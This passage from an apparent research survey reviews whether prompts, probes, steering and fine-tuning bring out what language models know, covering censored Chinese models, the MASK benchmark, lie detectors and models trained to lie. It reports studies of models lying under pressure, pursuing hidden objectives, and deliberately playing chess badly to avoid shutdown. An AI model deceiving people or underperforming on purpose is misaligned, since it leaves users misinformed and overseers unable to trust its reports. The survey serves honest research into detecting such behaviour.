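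Yang and Jia then trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones in three other sets of questions, and applied them to the hidden states at the end of each answer. The probes gave high scores to answers the models stood by and low scores to ones they retracted, whether or not those answers were right. Yang and Jia conclude that models fail to retract a wrong answer when they internally believe it.

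This seems to conflict with how they chose the answers, since the same models had given replies that contradicted them. But a model doesn't have to recall someone's birthplace every time it mentions the person. The hidden state after "Hillary Clinton" may reflect how well a famous New York politician fits the question, and the model may recall Chicago only when asked where she was born. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong answers in the probe's training data, so the probe may have learned to detect GPT-4-turbo's kind of error and missed the errors that the tested models make themselves.

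Yang and Jia tested whether the signal affects behaviour. They computed a direction from right and wrong answers, as Du and colleagues had from true and false statements, and added or subtracted it at the last token of each new answer. Steering towards "incorrect" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, while steering towards "correct" almost eliminated retractions.

Llama's results on the birthplace questions show what kind of change this was. The right-hand column is calculated from the published precision and recall by assuming that half of the test answers were right, an assumption that fits the figures.

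| | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 25% | 3% |
| The word "is" added after the answer | 57% | 12% |
| Steered towards "incorrect" | 93% | 87% |
| Steered towards "correct" | 1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on labelled answers | 85% | 24% |

Steering made Llama reject almost everything. The direction therefore controls whether the model retracts, but steering along it doesn't help the model tell which answers are wrong. Fine-tuning did help, though less on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data.

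Adding "is" had an effect because, without it, Llama ended its reply right after the name 74% of the time, leaving no room for a correction. The extra word made it continue, often with a fact about the person that exposed the mistake. But it made no difference on the questions about celebrities' children.

These results suggest that the instruction "make sure your answer is correct" has limited effect. If the model evaluates its answer using only the state it is in after answering, it will usually classify a wrong answer as correct. A prompt that makes it recall the relevant facts is more likely to reveal the mistake.

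### Cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) had already used such follow-up questions to detect errors. One model acts as an examiner and writes questions about a claim. The model that made the claim answers them, and the examiner can ask further questions before deciding whether the claim is correct. The same model can fill both roles under different prompts.

In one example, the examiner checked the claim that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard. It asked, among other things, whether emperors commonly wore beards and whether any record showed Augustus with one. The answers were no, and the examiner rejected the claim.

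With the ChatGPT of 2023 in both roles, cross-examination caught 71% to 77% of false claims on four sets of factual questions. Asking the model directly whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36%. A model could catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious, but that isn't the main explanation here. The published figures for trivia imply the following rates:

| | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
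|---|---|---|
| Asking "are you sure?" | 18% | 1% |
| Cross-examination | 72% | 4% |

The extra questions therefore made the model much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the first set of questions, since the examiner still caught 68% to 73% of false claims without follow-ups.

Cross-examination gets the model to write down related facts and then checks whether they fit the claim, so it doesn't need to read an internal signal of truth. The models tested this way are now old, and current ones that reason before replying can do some of this checking themselves. But comparing two answers still helped the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested.

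### When a probe classifies better than the model

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared probes with the models' own classifications in four tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model whether each of 920 user requests needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether carrying it out would change something, as booking a flight would. These labels describe what a request requires, not whether a statement is true. They trained the probes to predict the same labels from the hidden states before the model replied.

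| All three labels correct | Probe | The model when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 69.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.5% | 54.4% |

For Llama, the probe alone was right on 30% of the requests, and the model alone on 4%.

But the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models' prompt contained only definitions and four examples. Some labels also follow conventions that are easy to misapply, such as counting "Find a hotel" as a request that changes nothing, even if the user probably intends to book one. After training on the same 1,600 requests, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs got 83% of the requests right, more than any of the models did when asked. Labelled examples could therefore explain much of the gap.

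On a separate set of requests with misleading wording, the probes got 58% to 62% right, compared with 39% for the word-counting classifier. The hidden states therefore contained useful information beyond word counts. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt or further training might let the models express that information.

### Asking a model about a known internal signal

A model asked "Is your answer true?" could base its reply on a signal like the one a probe finds, on further facts it recalls, or on how often such answers are right. Introspection experiments try to distinguish these possibilities by adding a known signal to the model's hidden states and asking the model about it.

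Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- The model describes its internal state accurately.
- The description depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description. (Lindsey calls this "grounding", which is not the same as grounding an instruction.)
- The dependence is internal. A model that notices its own strange output and infers that something is wrong doesn't qualify.
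- The model represents the fact about its state before putting it into words. A push towards the word "love" might make it say "I am thinking about love" without having registered any such thought.

Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition.

To create a signal for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's hidden state after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average state for other words. In a separate prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into a model and asked whether it detected one, adding this signal to its hidden states while it answered. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before using the word and identify the concept correctly.

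Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers among the 2025 models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The same injections didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions more often, so they hadn't simply made it more agreeable.

The wording of the question mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Explaining what to look for seems to help a model connect the request to the signal. Base models reported a concept no more often when one was present than when none was, so this connection probably depends on later training.

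Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that wording had a larger effect on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation and then asked the model about them. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although a logit-lens analysis showed clear signs of detection in its hidden states, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

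This is a clear case of a prompt bringing out information that was in a model's hidden states but missing from its answers. The document may have worked largely by lowering the model's threshold for saying yes, which would produce many correct reports and few false ones if the internal signal already separated injections from ordinary text well. But the model's answers also became more informative about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The information rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of about 3.2 for perfect identification.

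However, an injected concept is an artificial disturbance, which a model may detect more easily than an ordinary mistake. Detecting that "dust" is unexpectedly active doesn't require information about whether any statement is true.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also includes a test closer to asking a model about its own answer. Lindsey forced the model to give an irrelevant one-word reply, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the reply an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before the reply, the model more often accepted it as intentional, so it used its earlier internal state to judge whether the answer was its own. Such a check could help a model notice words someone else put in its reply, but it wouldn't expose a false answer the model was going to give anyway.

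*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more natural test of beliefs, in which models could often report which of their internal beliefs was dominant after seeing labelled examples. The researchers also inserted a hidden state encoding a competing belief while keeping the text the same, and found that the state causally affected the report. This is better evidence than accurate reports alone, because the text can't explain the change in the reports.

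### Changing an internal signal on request

An instruction might also change a model's internal signals rather than ask for a report on them. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In every model tested, the hidden states represented the word more strongly than when the model was told not to think about it. In the newer models, the signal faded by the last layer, so it could be present without pushing the model to write the word.

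This shows that an instruction can change a model's hidden states without changing the text. But the instruction identified which signal to change by naming the concept. "Answer correctly" names correctness, though doing so may not activate whatever separates a true answer from a false one.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used examples to try to teach models about particular directions in their own activations. They showed a model sentences labeled according to its activations along one direction, then asked it to label new sentences or to produce activations that matched a given label. Models succeeded with some directions and not others, and their performance depended on factors such as the number of examples and how easy the direction was to interpret.

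In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object that a model could do this without access to its activations. If the sentences with one label describe kind acts and the others describe cruel ones, the model can continue the pattern by writing or planning something kind. Its hidden states will then change because of what the sentence is about.

Researchers designed a test in which the text gives no such clue. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to maximise a score between 0 and 100. The score came from a probe on the model's hidden states, but the prompt didn't say what the probe measured. One condition, for example, rewarded hidden states that the probe classified as true, and another rewarded the opposite. A model that could find and control the signal should have moved it in opposite directions in these two conditions.

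Aoki and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, using probes for truth, sentiment and moral acceptability. They measured the probe's output and the model's answer when asked about the sentence.

| Probe | Tests with a significant effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 24 of 40 |
| Moral acceptability | 13 of 40 |
| Truth | 8 of 40 |

Even the significant effects were small, below half a standard deviation. In the sentiment test, the signal rose over the 50 turns whether the score rewarded positive states, rewarded negative ones or was random. Without those comparisons, researchers could have mistaken this drift for control.

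The test was also very demanding because the model had to work out the meaning of an unexplained number, which an ordinary request for a correct answer doesn't require. Failure on this test suggests that these models can't readily find an arbitrary truth signal from feedback in the prompt, but training could still have linked ordinary words such as "correct" to a useful signal.

### Self-reports that don't come from the state they describe

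A model can describe itself correctly without inspecting its own structure. Lindsey gives the example that a model can say it is a transformer because it learned to say so in training.

Aoki and colleagues describe a less obvious case involving sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In an earlier experiment, a model could identify its temperature after writing a sentence. Later researchers asked for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence and found that the model usually reported a high temperature after the first and a low one after the second, whatever the real setting was. Another model could judge the temperature just as well from the same text, so the self-reports seem to have come from reading the sentence.

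A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also be wrong because it comes from something other than the process that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises research on the circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combines one path that estimates the total with another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. This explanation matches how people describe addition rather than how the model reached its correct answer.

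The same research suggests how a model can decline to answer without checking whether it has the relevant fact. Claude has a circuit that is active by default and leads it to say that it can't answer. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates features for known people and things, which suppress the circuit, so the model answers. For the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays active and the model declines. When Anthropic artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently claimed that Batkin played chess.

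Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had found similar directions in other models' hidden states. These directions indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other subject, and steering with them could make a model refuse questions about subjects it knew.

According to Lindsey, the recognition mechanism appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve information about the subject. "I don't know who that is" can therefore be a correct self-report even though the model never attempted to recall anything. The report relies on an internal signal of how familiar the name is.

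Anthropic found that this signal can fail when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The recognition can still suppress the default refusal, and Claude then makes something up. If training has linked "abstain if unsure" mainly to name recognition, the instruction would work well for an unfamiliar name like Michael Batkin but would do little to prevent false details about someone famous. Anthropic manipulated the circuit directly, so its experiments don't show whether an instruction affects it this way.

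## Prompting models that were trained to withhold or misstate what they know

When a model answers an ordinary question wrongly, it is hard to tell whether it had the right answer. There is less doubt if its developers trained it to avoid certain facts. If the model denies a fact in most replies but states it correctly in others, it has the information, and the training explains why it usually denies the fact.

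Such models are also a hard test for prompts that ask for honesty. An ordinary error may come from weak recall or a misplaced threshold, but these models were deliberately trained to favour the false answer, so a prompt such as "be honest" has to overcome that training.

### Censored topics in Chinese models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies open models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse to answer, change the subject or state falsehoods when users ask about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong movement or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B replied that the government had always protected and promoted them. But it occasionally answers questions about Uyghurs truthfully.

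The researchers built their test in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics.
2. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept 100 questions with very low scores, using 10 for practice and 90 for the test.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these topics, answered each question 20 times. The researchers split its answers into separate facts, had another model check them, and kept those that appeared at least three times. This gave over 1,500 reference facts.
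4. Each censored model answered each test question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash recorded which reference facts each reply mentioned or contradicted, and gave the reply an "honesty score" from 0 to 100.

The honesty score measures accuracy and completeness, since it compares a reply with outside facts and not with what the model represents as true. The choice of questions also favours those that produce falsehoods over those that the models always refuse, because in step 2 a refusal scored 50 and a false statement scored close to 0.

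Casademunt and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They tried several honesty prompts on the practice questions and kept the best one for each model. The larger model's prompt began "Be completely honest. Never lie, mislead, or withhold factual information." They told the smaller model to act as a neutral encyclopedia and give complete, accurate information.

Another method put 16 questions from *TruthfulQA* before the real question, each with a correct answer the model had written. Honesty fine-tuning trained the models on conversations in which an assistant answers honestly despite an instruction to deceive, or admits to an earlier deception. None of these conversations were about the censored topics. The researchers also tried several ways to get around the trained refusals, including sampling text outside the usual chat format.

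The last column below pools the ten replies to each question and counts a fact as recovered if more replies stated it correctly than contradicted it.

| Qwen3-32B | Honesty score | Replies with a falsehood | Refusals | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.8 | 36.6% | 6.4% | 68.8% |
| Honesty prompt | 52.3 | 35.2% | 4.9% | 76.1% |
| Truthful examples | 66.1 | 20.7% | 4.6% | 85.9% |
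| Outside the chat format | 62.9 | 16.9% | 5.2% | 85.1% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 4.1% | 77.3% |

| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Honesty score | Replies with a falsehood | Refusals | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.2 | 45.4% | 17.6% | 26.5% |
| Honesty prompt | 19.8 | 36.2% | 35.4% | 26.9% |
| Truthful examples | 25.8 | 48.4% | 13.1% | 49.7% |
| Outside the chat format | 34.8 | 29.4% | 5.1% | 60.9% |
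| Honesty fine-tuning | 40.2 | 37.0% | 0.9% | 73.2% |

For comparison, GPT-4.1-mini had an honesty score of 94.0, and 3.9% of its replies contained a falsehood.

The honesty prompt raised the larger model's score by almost 10 points, mainly because the model made more true statements. The average reply included 57.2% of the reference facts, up from 44.9%. Most replies still contained a falsehood, and the share that did barely changed.

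In the smaller model, the honesty prompt mostly produced refusals. Falsehoods seem to have become less common, but only because the model answered less often. Assuming refusals contain no falsehoods, then without the prompt about 55% of the replies that answered contained a falsehood, and with it about 56% did. The "Professor Smith" prompt had a similar effect on GPT-3. Even over ten replies, the smaller model gave almost no more of the facts with the honesty prompt than without it.

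After fine-tuning on unrelated conversations, the same model gave 73.2% of the missing facts. Those conversations can't have supplied the facts, so the model already had them. This is the clearest case so far in which asking a model to be honest failed to bring out information it had.

Other prompts recovered far more facts than the request for honesty did. Giving the model truthful examples and sampling outside the chat format both worked, and both change only the text the model receives. Why they work is less clear. Random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also made replies much more honest when used as examples, so Casademunt and colleagues suspect that a long context mostly weakens the model's censorship. Fine-tuning on ordinary data had some of the same effect, though data about honesty worked better. Much of the gain may therefore come from disrupting the habit of withholding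 facts rather than from what the model has learned about the word "honest".

The two strongest prompt-based methods also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15.3 to 76.9 with truthful examples and to 82.6 outside the chat format. Qwen3.5-397B's score rose from 27.1 to 50.5 and 75.6, respectively. When given the examples, DeepSeek-R1 often noted in its written reasoning that the user had been asking a range of factual questions, which seems to have led it to treat the sensitive question as another factual one. Casademunt and colleagues didn't test the plain honesty request on these larger models, so its weakness in the 8B model may not extend to them.

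No method removed every falsehood. The best result came from prompting DeepSeek-R1 outside the chat format, but 5.6% of its replies still contained a falsehood, not far above GPT-4.1-mini's 3.9%.

### Asking the censored model to judge its replies

A model can also be useful if it can identify a false reply after giving it. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its own replies as though another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. They also asked each model, in the same conversation, whether its last reply had contained inaccurate or biased statements.

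The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on true replies and the accuracy on false ones. Guessing scores 50%.

| Who or what judged the reply | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model, as if another model had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model, asked about its last reply | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| A linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

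When the reply appeared to come from elsewhere, Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its false replies, compared with 90% for the uncensored model. The smaller model flagged 96%, compared with 99%. The smaller model's overall score was lower because it also flagged 29% of its true replies, though that figure is uncertain because it gave few of them. The censored models were therefore almost as good at spotting their own falsehoods as the uncensored model. By contrast, models often maintain that their ordinary factual mistakes are correct.

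The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When asked directly about its last reply, the smaller model reported an inaccuracy after 21% of its false replies and 52% of its true ones, which is worse than guessing. Someone who tried only this question would have concluded that the model couldn't tell its false replies from its true ones.

These scores probably overstate how well the method would do across all replies, because the researchers left out those on which their measures of honesty disagreed. The models may also have relied partly on tone. In this test, replies that sound like official statements are more often false, so a judge could use tone as a clue without checking any facts.

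The probe provides some separate evidence. It was trained on pairs of conversations that ended in the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In one conversation, the user had asked for accurate information, and in the other, for false information. A probe trained this way might detect the instruction more than the truth, but this one also worked on censored replies, which were given without any instruction to lie. On Qwen3-32B, however, it flagged 43% of the true replies as false.

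A model's judgements of its own replies could also make repeated sampling more useful, because someone could discard the replies it marks as false.

### Answers under pressure

A prompt can also pressure a model to misstate a fact. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what models answer when asked neutrally with what they answer when a situation gives them a reason to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

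A pressure prompt puts the model in a role or task in which the truth is inconvenient. Separately, the researchers ask about the proposition three times with no pressure. For yes/no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. Another language model extracts the claim S from the answer under pressure, and the model has lied if S differs from B. The score is

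honesty = 1 − P(lie)

A model that dodges the question, or gives inconsistent neutral answers, doesn't count as having lied.

GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples and was explicitly honest in 21.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and was explicitly honest in 47.6%. The models often seemed able to recognise whether they had lied. When a follow-up question released GPT-4o from its role and asked about its reply, its answer matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the clear cases.

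Ren and colleagues then prefaced each scenario with a line asking the model to respond honestly and truthfully. This raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points for Llama-2-13B. Without the line, those models had lied in 21.5% and 24.7% of the examples, so it prevented over half of the smaller model's lies and about a third of the larger one's. Training the models to shift their internal representations towards honesty raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points.

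An honesty prompt worked better here than in the small censored model, but the scoring may account for part of the difference. A model that evades the question gets the same credit as one that tells the truth, so the prompt may have turned some lies into evasions.

The task is also different, because this benchmark defines a belief as something the model states when asked neutrally, so there is always a prompt that brings it out. The honesty line only has to override another instruction in the same prompt, whereas in the censored models it has to override training that makes them answer the neutral question falsely.

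Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models lie much less under this kind of pressure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports honesty rates on the benchmark of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The equivalent figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, calculated from its rate of lying, is 73.4%. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to lie more, partly because small models often had no stable belief to contradict. The later scores suggest that training can reverse that tendency.

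### Models trained to lie, then trained to be honest

In November 2025, Anthropic published tests of honesty methods on 32 dishonest models, including some that researchers had trained to lie about particular facts. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, fine-tuning the models to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. The training data was unrelated to the subjects of the test. Adding certain prompts to the fine-tuned models raised the rate to 65%.

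The 65% therefore results from both training and prompting. The prompts added 13 points, but the models had already been trained to be honest when a prompt encouraged dishonesty. The same prompts might help less in a model without that training. This would follow from Yoav Goldberg's account of instructions, because such training strengthens the link between a request for honesty and honest behaviour. The 8B censored model also fits this account, since it had no such training and barely responded to the request.

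More elaborate methods in the Anthropic study, including truth probes and steering towards honesty, did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. Asking a model to classify its own statements detected lies with an AUC of 0.82. Using an honesty-tuned model as the classifier raised the AUC only to 0.88.

Models can also be trained to admit more when someone questions them later. The same digest describes *Spilling the Beans*, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting to factual errors. The model then also admitted to hidden objectives in more complicated tasks, which it had never done before, and revealed 28% to 100% of the details depending on the task. It still pursued those objectives, so the training helps only users who ask follow-up questions.

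### Whether the model believes the fact it contradicts

These results count as evidence about hidden knowledge only if the models still hold the belief they contradict. Suppose a researcher trains a model to say that the sky is green. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that earlier studies often failed to check what such training had done. Building on earlier work, they distinguish three possibilities:

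- The model still represents the sky as blue and says the opposite, which is a lie.
- The model has come to represent the sky as green, so its answer is honest and wrong.
- The model has learned to produce "green" in response to certain questions, as a reflex that involves no judgement about the sky.

An honesty prompt could help in the first case. In the second, a perfectly honest model would still say "green". In the third, the outcome would depend on whether the prompt interrupted the reflex.

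*Did you lie?*, by Cooney and colleagues, surveys seven families of open models that researchers had trained to misbehave. For most of the families, it reports only limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The models' creators had generally checked that the behaviour appeared, which was enough for their purposes, but not whether a consistent belief lay behind it. Training may also change what a model believes. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an October 2025 study in which fine-tuning on made-up documents sometimes gave models what looked like genuine beliefs in false facts.

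Some of the answers still counted as dishonest in Anthropic's November study could therefore be sincere errors, in which case 65% understates how well the methods worked. It could also overstate how well they worked, if some answers counted as honest only because the training had disrupted an automatic response.

The objection applies less strongly to the censored Chinese models, which produced the suppressed facts without anyone teaching them and usually classified their own contrary statements as false. But a model trained on a lot of text will have learned both the official account of Tiananmen Square and the accounts published abroad, and might give either one depending on the context without representing either as true. Reciting the suppressed facts doesn't rule this out. The classification results are better evidence, because the researchers asked about accuracy and the models' answers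 mostly agreed with the reference facts.

For a more reliable test, Cooney and colleagues built 13 reasoning models with hidden beliefs. They used each model's written reasoning to verify its belief and checked that the belief also affected tasks outside the training data. They then tested four lie detectors: a language model that read the written reasoning, a detector that used output probabilities, and two probes on the hidden states.

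All four detectors had looked promising on an easier test, in which prompts gave ordinary models various motives to lie. That test covered 31 open models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the detectors did better on the more capable ones. But on the 13 specially trained models, the probes and the probability-based detector were much less accurate. Only the judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

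That last result is partly due to selection, because Cooney and colleagues chose models whose beliefs showed up in their written reasoning, which favours a detector that reads it. The fall in the other detectors' accuracy is more informative, because there was unusually good evidence that these models believed something other than what they said. So if a probe fails on a model trained to lie, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the truth. And a probe that catches models lying on instruction may miss one that was trained to lie.

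### Trained and prompted lie detectors

Asking a model about its lies seems to work fairly well. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used about 200,000 labelled replies from eight families of models to test whether training a model on labelled lies works better.

The lies came from 12 settings. Some used scenarios from *The MASK Benchmark*. In another, a model played chess badly because its prompt said it would be shut down if it played too well. In a third, the model learned from earlier examples that a star marked the right option, then got a question with the star beside a wrong one. It picked the starred option and justified it with plausible reasons that didn't mention the star.

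Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about their own replies. They trained the models on half the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half.

| | AUC |
|---|---|
| Kinds of lie seen in training, before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| Kinds of lie seen in training, after fine-tuning | 0.95 |
| New kinds of lie, after fine-tuning | 0.70–0.75 |

On the new kinds of lies, the fine-tuned detector barely beat prompting without fine-tuning. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with only simple prompts. This suggests that stronger models could already recognise such lies when asked. But the transcripts often showed the pressure to lie, and in one setting the system prompt told the model to lie, so a careful reader could have caught many of these lies without any information about the model's internal state.

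The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each setting. Training them on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped them detect deliberate bad play at chess, which also involves a false claim of inability. Training them on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Christiano and colleagues' problem of the two reporters is similar.

Models of every size detected lies better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" The censored Qwen models showed the same pattern. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character, and that a third-person question takes it out of the role. The prompts also differed in other ways. The basic third-person version let the model explain its judgement before giving a score, while the basic direct version allowed only a one-letter answer.

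They also consider three possible reasons why training failed to carry over. First, a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. If the star determined the choice and a separate process produced the explanation, "Did you lie?" asks about something the model can't inspect, and more labelling won't change that. Second, some supposed lies may be reflexes, as when an unsure model switches to the answer a user prefers. Third, the role may change what the model represents as true, as Lampinen and colleagues' results on long conversations also suggested. A model playing a drug company's spokesperson might then blame a recall on faulty packaging without contradicting anything it represented as true at that moment.

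The labels were uncertain. When GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case, about a quarter changed. In cases where a model might have favoured its own earlier statements, 46% of the labels changed. Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels, although this can't easily explain why the same methods did so well on familiar kinds of lie.

Dishonesty in these models may also be a collection of separate habits, with no single thing for a detector to find. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning had nearly the same wider effects as training them on true reasoning. Even learning to contradict facts the models knew led to little dishonesty on unrelated matters. If the habits are separate, a request to be honest may stop one without affecting the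 others.

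## Changing activations or weights instead of the prompt

Instead of changing the prompt, developers can edit a model's hidden states while it writes or train its weights further. Either method can work where a request fails. For example, honesty fine-tuning on unrelated conversations got the smaller censored Qwen model to state many facts that an honesty prompt hadn't brought out. But researchers often compare these methods with a bare question, when a better prompt would be a fairer comparison.

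### Shifting attention heads towards truth

The best-known edit, from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), changes the outputs of attention heads. Li and colleagues mainly used LLaMA-7B, a base model, and the questions in *TruthfulQA*, which each have several true and false answers.

1. Feed the model a question together with one of its answers, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. Repeat this for all the answers.
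2. Train a separate linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.
3. Choose the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues chose 48.
4. For each chosen head, find the direction θ that points from its average output over false answers to its average output over true ones.
5. While the model writes a new answer, shift the output *x* of each chosen head at every token:

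x′ = x + α · σ · θ

Here θ has length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, and α sets the strength of the edit (15 in the main experiment). A head gets the same shift whatever the question is.

Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The combined score multiplies the two rates, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". In the comparison below, each method could learn from only 5% of the questions (about 40).

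| LLaMA-7B on *TruthfulQA* | True | Combined score | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Inference-time intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and intervention | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

Shifting the heads in a random direction had almost no effect in a separate test, so the direction matters. But worked examples in the prompt produced as many true answers as the edit and a higher combined score. The edit also lowered the share of informative answers from about 97% to 89%, calculated by dividing the combined score by the share of true answers.

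Li and colleagues had more success with two tuned models when they used half the questions to find the directions and tested on the other half. The combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna. Directions found on *TruthfulQA* also helped LLaMA-7B a little on other tests. On TriviaQA, for instance, it chose the true answer over a plausible false one 91.1% of the time, up from 89.6%.

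Their method reads a head's output after a complete answer but has to guide the model while it is still writing. In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) reduced this mismatch by cutting off each training answer at a random point. They also trained several probes on each head, at right angles to one another, to capture different aspects of truth. Fewer than half of the 48 best heads found from the cut-off answers were among those found from complete answers, which suggests that judging a finished answer and writing one rely on partly different signals.

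With these changes, Llama-2-7B's share of true answers rose from 40.8% to 74.5%. The combined score rose less, from 37.5% to 56.0%, because about a quarter of the answers were uninformative, up from 8%. Most of the benefit came from cutting the answers short. For LLaMA-7B, that step alone raised the combined score from 29.6% to 49.7%, and the extra probes added only half a point.

In Chen and colleagues' comparison using few examples, prompting again beat the edit alone, by 45.9% to 41.5%. Combining the two reached 57.5%, so the edit brought out something that worked examples missed. The models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

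### Making the answer follow the probe

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) introduces KAPPA, an edit that, unlike a fixed shift, adapts to each question. KAPPA uses two linear probes trained on the same hidden state. The knowledge probe learns to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learns to predict the option the model will choose. Each probe produces one score per option.

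They measure the gap between knowledge and prediction in two ways. Agreement is the share of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model favour the same option. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also accounts for confidence, and is 0 when the probe's probability for each option equals the model's.

KAPPA then makes the smallest change to the hidden state *h* that gives the prediction probe the knowledge probe's scores:

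h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

The columns of W are the prediction probe's weights for each option, *k* is the list of knowledge scores, and *p* is the list of prediction scores. Park and colleagues multiply *k* by 10 or 30 before making the edit. For example, the knowledge scores might be 1.2 for option A and 0.4 for option B, and the prediction scores 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. With a multiplier of 10, the edit changes the prediction scores to 12 for A and 4 for B, so later layers receive a strong signal for A.

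The table shows accuracy when they edited six layers:

| | Model's answers | Knowledge probe | Answers after KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, *TruthfulQA* | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, age stereotypes | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *TruthfulQA* | 58.8% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, age stereotypes | 83.2% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
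| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 47.8% | 50.3% | 49.2% |

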